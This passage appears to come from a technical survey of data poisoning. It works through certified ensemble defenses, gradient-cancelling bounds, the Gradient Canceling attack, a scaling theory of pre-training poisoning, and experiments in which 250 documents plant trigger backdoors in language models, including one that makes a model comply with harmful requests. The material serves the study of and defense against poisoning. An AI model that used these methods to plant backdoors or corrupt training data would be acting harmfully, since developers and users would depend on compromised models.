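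A larger problem is the small size of the shards: splitting the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into 250 shards leaves 200 for each model, about 20 per class. Using more shards can make the ensemble tolerate more poison, but each model becomes less accurate and the votes become more divided. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reduces this trade-off by using each sample to train several models, assigned by a fixed scheme. This improves the certificates, even though one poisoned sample can then affect several votes.

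*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition ensembles come within a constant factor of the best possible robustness against arbitrary poisoned samples if their models learn from as few samples as possible. The argument depends on an unproven conjecture. If the conjecture is right, the main way to tolerate more poison is to find learning algorithms that need less data.

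## How far poisoning can be shown to move a model

Certificates give upper bounds on the most damage poisoning can do, and known attacks give lower bounds. One way to narrow the gap is to work out which parameter vectors poisoned data can produce.

### When clean and poisoned gradients cancel

Suppose an attacker wants training to end at a particular parameter vector, the target. Training can settle there only if the average gradient is zero, so the poisoned samples must cancel the pull of the clean ones:

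(1 − ρ) · (average clean gradient) + ρ · (average poisoned gradient) = 0

If the average clean gradient at the target has length g, and no poisoned sample has a gradient longer than G, this requires

ρ ≥ g / (g + G).

With g = 0.1 and G = 1.9, the attacker needs at least 5% of the training data.

In the mean-estimation example, a sample z has the gradient θ − z. If all clean samples are 0 and all poisoned ones are 10, the gradients at θ = 0.5 are 0.5 and −9.5, and the condition again gives exactly 5%. An attacker with 5% of the data can therefore hold the estimate at 0.5 but no farther from 0. The worst case approaches this same limit in long training.

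Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, call target parameters "poisoning reachable" if adding some set of samples makes the total training gradient zero there. This differs from membership in the reachable set because it covers only points with zero gradient and doesn't depend on the initial parameters or the number of steps. Training that stops early can end at other points, and gradient descent may never reach a given zero-gradient point from its initial parameters.

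For a strongly convex loss, the condition also limits how far poisoning can move the optimum. If the curvature is at least h, the clean gradient at distance d from the clean optimum has norm at least hd. With h = 0.1, G = 1 and 1% poison, the poisoned optimum is therefore within 0.101 of the clean one. If the attacker replaces clean samples instead of adding new ones, the missing clean gradients also count and the limit rises to 0.2, the same as the drift bound for these constants. Deep networks have no such limit, because parameter vectors far apart can all have small clean gradients. The exponential drift bounds don't give a useful limit for deep networks either.

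### Thresholds for classifiers

Lu and colleagues show that linear regression with squared loss has no poisoning threshold if the attacker can submit any numbers. A single sample's gradient can then be as large as the attacker likes, so any positive fraction of poisoned data can produce any target parameters.

Logistic regression behaves differently. Let z be a sample's features multiplied by its label of ±1, and let m = θ·z be its margin, which is positive if the model classifies the sample correctly. Then

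θ · gradient = −m / (1 + e^m).

This value can be arbitrarily large for misclassified samples, but it never falls below −0.28. At a target that misclassifies most clean data, the clean average is positive, so a descent step on the clean data would shorten θ. To keep θ at the target, the attacker needs poisoned samples with negative values, and each can offset at most 0.28, however large its features are. The number of poisoned samples per clean sample must therefore be at least the clean average divided by 0.28.

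In a one-parameter model where every clean sample has z = 1, the target θ = −1 misclassifies every clean sample. Its clean average is 0.73, so the attacker needs 2.6 poisoned samples for each clean one. The target θ = −0.1 also misclassifies every clean sample, but its clean average is 0.053, so 19 poisoned samples per 100 clean ones are enough if each has a z of about −13. If z can't go below −1, the attacker needs 111 per 100 clean ones.

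The threshold for one bad target does not certify the model's accuracy, because the attacker can choose another target with a lower threshold. A guarantee about accuracy needs the lowest threshold among all bad parameter vectors, but Lu and colleagues note that checking a large set of targets may not be computationally feasible.

### From the condition to an attack

Lu and colleagues also use the condition to build an attack, Gradient Canceling, which refines an earlier method. The attacker fixes a target and adjusts the poisoned samples until their gradients at the target cancel those of the clean data. Since the target stays fixed, the attacker doesn't have to retrain the model after every adjustment.

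The damage from a poisoning attack depends more on which parameters it steers the model towards than on how far it moves them. On MNIST, an earlier attack that added 3% poisoned samples changed the parameters of a logistic regression by 2.45 times their original size, but accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 89.6%. Overwriting the parameters directly lowered accuracy to 69.8% with a change of only 0.5 times their size. A small convolutional network showed the same pattern, with 98.0% accuracy after poisoning and 73.2% after a smaller direct change. Lu and colleagues used such overwritten models as targets for Gradient Canceling and report much stronger attacks than earlier ones, on models from logistic regression to residual networks.

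*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) argues that attacks on overall accuracy should produce gradients that are much longer than the clean ones and point the opposite way. Poisoned gradients need both properties to cancel the clean ones when ρ is small. At 5% poison, their average must be 19 times as long as the clean average. Clipping makes this harder by limiting gradient length. If clipping lowers G from 1.9 to 0.4 and leaves the clean average at 0.1, the minimum poisoned fraction in the first example rises from 5% to 20%.

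### A solvable theory of pre-training

Developers usually stop training a language model long before it converges. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, study how damage depends on the length of training and on the poisoned fraction ρ, counted here in tokens. They measure damage as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, compared with a clean model of the same size at the same stage of training. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so when the relative increase is small, it roughly equals the increase in loss.

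In their training runs, Halder and colleagues found that damage grew roughly as ρ^a, where ρ is the poisoned fraction of the data and a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. This differs from the ρ² growth expected from a simple argument. A little poison moves the optimum by a distance proportional to ρ, and since the loss is flat at the clean optimum, it rises with the square of that distance. In mean estimation, for example, the shift is 10ρ and the expected loss rises by ½(10ρ)², which is 0.125 at 5% poison and 0.5 at 10%.

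In their explanation, they linearise the network around a checkpoint saved late in training, much as kernel-based certificates linearise very wide networks around their initial parameters. The loss then has a fixed curvature in each direction. They also treat Adam's rescaling of the gradients as constant. Here, T is the sum of the learning rates over all steps since the checkpoint, not the number of steps.

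Suppose that poison adds a constant push f in a direction with curvature k. By time T, it has moved the parameters by

f · (1 − e^(−kT)) / k.

With f = 0.01 and a curvature of 1, the displacement soon reaches 0.01 and stays there. With a curvature of 0.001, it is 0.1 at T = 10 and 6.3 at T = 1,000. Longer training therefore lets poison move the model further in flat directions but not in steep ones.

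Over all directions together, the first-order displacement is

θ̃(T) − θ(T) ≈ ρψ(T), with ψ(T) = e^(−HT) ψ(0) + ψ_new(T),

where θ̃ is the poisoned run, θ the clean one and H the matrix of curvatures. The starting checkpoint matters through ψ(0). The poisoned run has already trained on poison before that point, so its checkpoint differs from the clean one, and further training shrinks this offset by e^(−kT) in each direction. The term ψ_new is the response to poison since the checkpoint. In the mean-estimation example, the curvature is 1, the offset is zero, and 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 give T = 5. The formula gives a shift of 0.5 · (1 − e^(−5)), or 0.497, which matches the exact worst case to three decimals.

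### How the damage grows with training time

The growth of ψ_new depends on how many flat directions there are. Halder and colleagues assume that the share of directions with curvature below x is proportional to x^α when x is small. For a 168-million-parameter model trained on 3 billion tokens, they estimated α at about 0.33. At that value, reducing x by a factor of 1,000 reduces the share by a factor of only about 10, so longer training keeps reaching flatter directions.

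They add assumptions about how strongly the clean signal and the poison act in these directions. The influence of new poison then grows as T^u, with u between 0 and 1. The part of the clean target that the model hasn't yet learned shrinks as T^(−b), with b larger than u, and the checkpoint offset shrinks as T^(−c). The damage has four parts:

| Source of damage | Proportional to | Effect of longer training |
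|---|---|---|
| Offset at the starting checkpoint | ρ · T^(−c) | Shrinks |
| Mismatch between training loss and test loss | ρ · T^u | Grows |
| Clean target not yet learned | ρ · T^(u−b) | Shrinks |
| Poison alone | ρ² · T^(2u) | Grows |

The first three parts are proportional to ρ because the clean model is not at the minimum of the test loss, so a small displacement changes that loss to first order. The change could also lower the loss, but the regimes below assume that it raises it.

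If the mismatch is the largest of these three, damage grows as ρT^u early in training and as ρ²T^(2u) later. The switch between the two happens at a time proportional to ρ^(−1/u).

If the unlearned part is the largest, damage first falls and then rises with training time. The turning point comes at a time proportional to ρ^(−1/(b+u)), and the damage there is proportional to ρ^a with

a = 2b / (b + u).

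For example, suppose the damage is ρT^(−0.5) + ½ρ²T, so that b = 1 and u = 0.5. The damage is lowest at T = 100 if ρ is one in a thousand, and at T = 10,000 if ρ is one in a million. The minimum is 10,000 times smaller in the second case, which corresponds to a = 4/3. With the measured α of 0.33 and the simplest choices Halder and colleagues suggest for the other constants, a is about 1.14. A dominant checkpoint offset produces the same kind of turning point, with c + u in place of b.

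### What the experiments test

Halder and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text. They inserted chat exchanges with a trigger in the user's message and either random text or a French translation in the reply. At the end of the planned training, the fitted exponent was higher for larger models. They place the smaller models in the mismatch regime, where the exponent falls from near 1 during training, and the larger ones in a regime where it rises from near 1. Size may not be the only difference between the models, since the largest model's stated training length is twice what the paper's formula gives.

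These runs are a weak test of the predicted exponents because the comparisons use models at about the same token count. At a fixed T, each regime is a sum of a term in ρ and a term in ρ², and a power law fitted to such a sum has an exponent between 1 and 2 even without a large share of flat directions. For instance, damage of ρ + 10ρ² rises from 0.011 at 1% poison to 0.2 at 10%, an apparent exponent of 1.26. The value 2b/(b + u) appears only if training gets longer as ρ gets smaller. An exponent below 1 can't come from this sum if both terms are positive, so the fall in the smaller models needs another explanation. Halder and colleagues assume that their runs ended near the crossover time, which they can't control directly.

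An exactly solvable regression problem provides firmer evidence. Each sample informs only one of the P parameters, and the chance that a sample's size exceeds t is t^(−q). The learner clips large samples at whatever level minimises the damage. With plenty of samples per parameter, the damage is proportional to ρ^(2−2/q), where ρ is the level of poisoning. If the number of samples per parameter stays fixed while ρ shrinks, the damage is proportional to ρ^(q/(q+2)). For q = 2, reducing ρ by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by a factor of 100 in the first case but only 10 in the second. The exponents differ because plentiful clean samples dilute the poison, whereas a single poisoned sample can largely determine a parameter when clean samples are scarce, so less poison only reduces the number of parameters affected. Simulations matched both exponents for q between 1.5 and 4.

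### A typical displacement, not a worst case

The function ψ(T) describes one kind of poison, but a certificate needs the largest displacement over every permitted kind. The difference can be large even if the linear theory is exact. Suppose that clean training has converged and that the loss has a curvature of 1 in 99 directions and 0.001 in one. At T = 1,000, poison that pushes by 0.01 in every direction, for a combined length of 0.1, has raised the loss by 0.025, while a push of the same length in the flat direction alone has raised it by 2.0, or 80 times as much.

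The theory also omits all higher-order effects of ρ without bounding them, and it applies only near a late checkpoint. Even a correct prediction of perplexity would not rule out a backdoor, and neither would a certificate for overall accuracy.

### Backdoors from 250 documents

Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes a language model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. They placed 100, 250 or 500 such documents at random positions in the training data of models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They also halved and doubled the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes. They trained every combination with three seeds, for a total of 72 models.

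The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and with 250 the increase in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

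In a second set of experiments, they resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5% gave similar success once the model had been trained on the same number of poisoned samples. Putting many poisoned samples in each batch made the attack less efficient, perhaps because it requires a certain number of separate gradient steps on poisoned data. The number of poisoned samples also mattered most when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

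Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. One version faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. This is consistent with the linear theory, in which an offset fades more slowly in flat directions than in steep ones.

The cancelling condition may explain why so little poison is enough. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so a model with the backdoor can have nearly the same clean gradient as one without it. If g is close to zero, so is the minimum fraction g/(g + G). A model that does badly on ordinary text usually has a much larger clean gradient, so an attacker who wants to produce such a model needs more poison. Halder and colleagues accordingly used larger fractions than backdoor studies do.

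### Fractions or counts

Clean data can undo some of the poison's effect, and how much they undo determines whether the fraction or the number of poisoned samples matters. When training is contractive, the drift bound tends to a limit proportional to the poisoned fraction ρ, so a fixed number of poisoned samples matters less as the dataset grows. If the loss is only convex, the bound depends on the number of poisoned steps. A backdoor with a rare trigger resembles the convex case because few clean samples counteract it.

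No sound method could certify that the 13-billion-parameter model's training resists this backdoor at a poisoned fraction of 0.00016%, because the attack succeeded at that fraction. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, so the experiments don't rule out a certificate for that number or fewer, but a better attack might succeed with that few.

Some guarantees stated in fractions have a tighter form in counts. The earlier limit for clipping and noise assumes poison in every batch. If only n batches contain poison, with one poisoned sample in each, then only those n steps add to the divergence, and no event's probability changes by more than

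G√n / (|B|σ),

where |B| is again the batch size. The size of the dataset no longer appears. For 250 poisoned documents and batches of 1,000, noise of σ = 0.16G keeps every change below 10 percentage points. The earlier example, with 1% of every batch poisoned for 10,000 steps, needed σ = 10G. Even the smaller amount is impractical for a model with 13 billion parameters, where the noise vector would be about 18,000 times as long as the longest possible average gradient.
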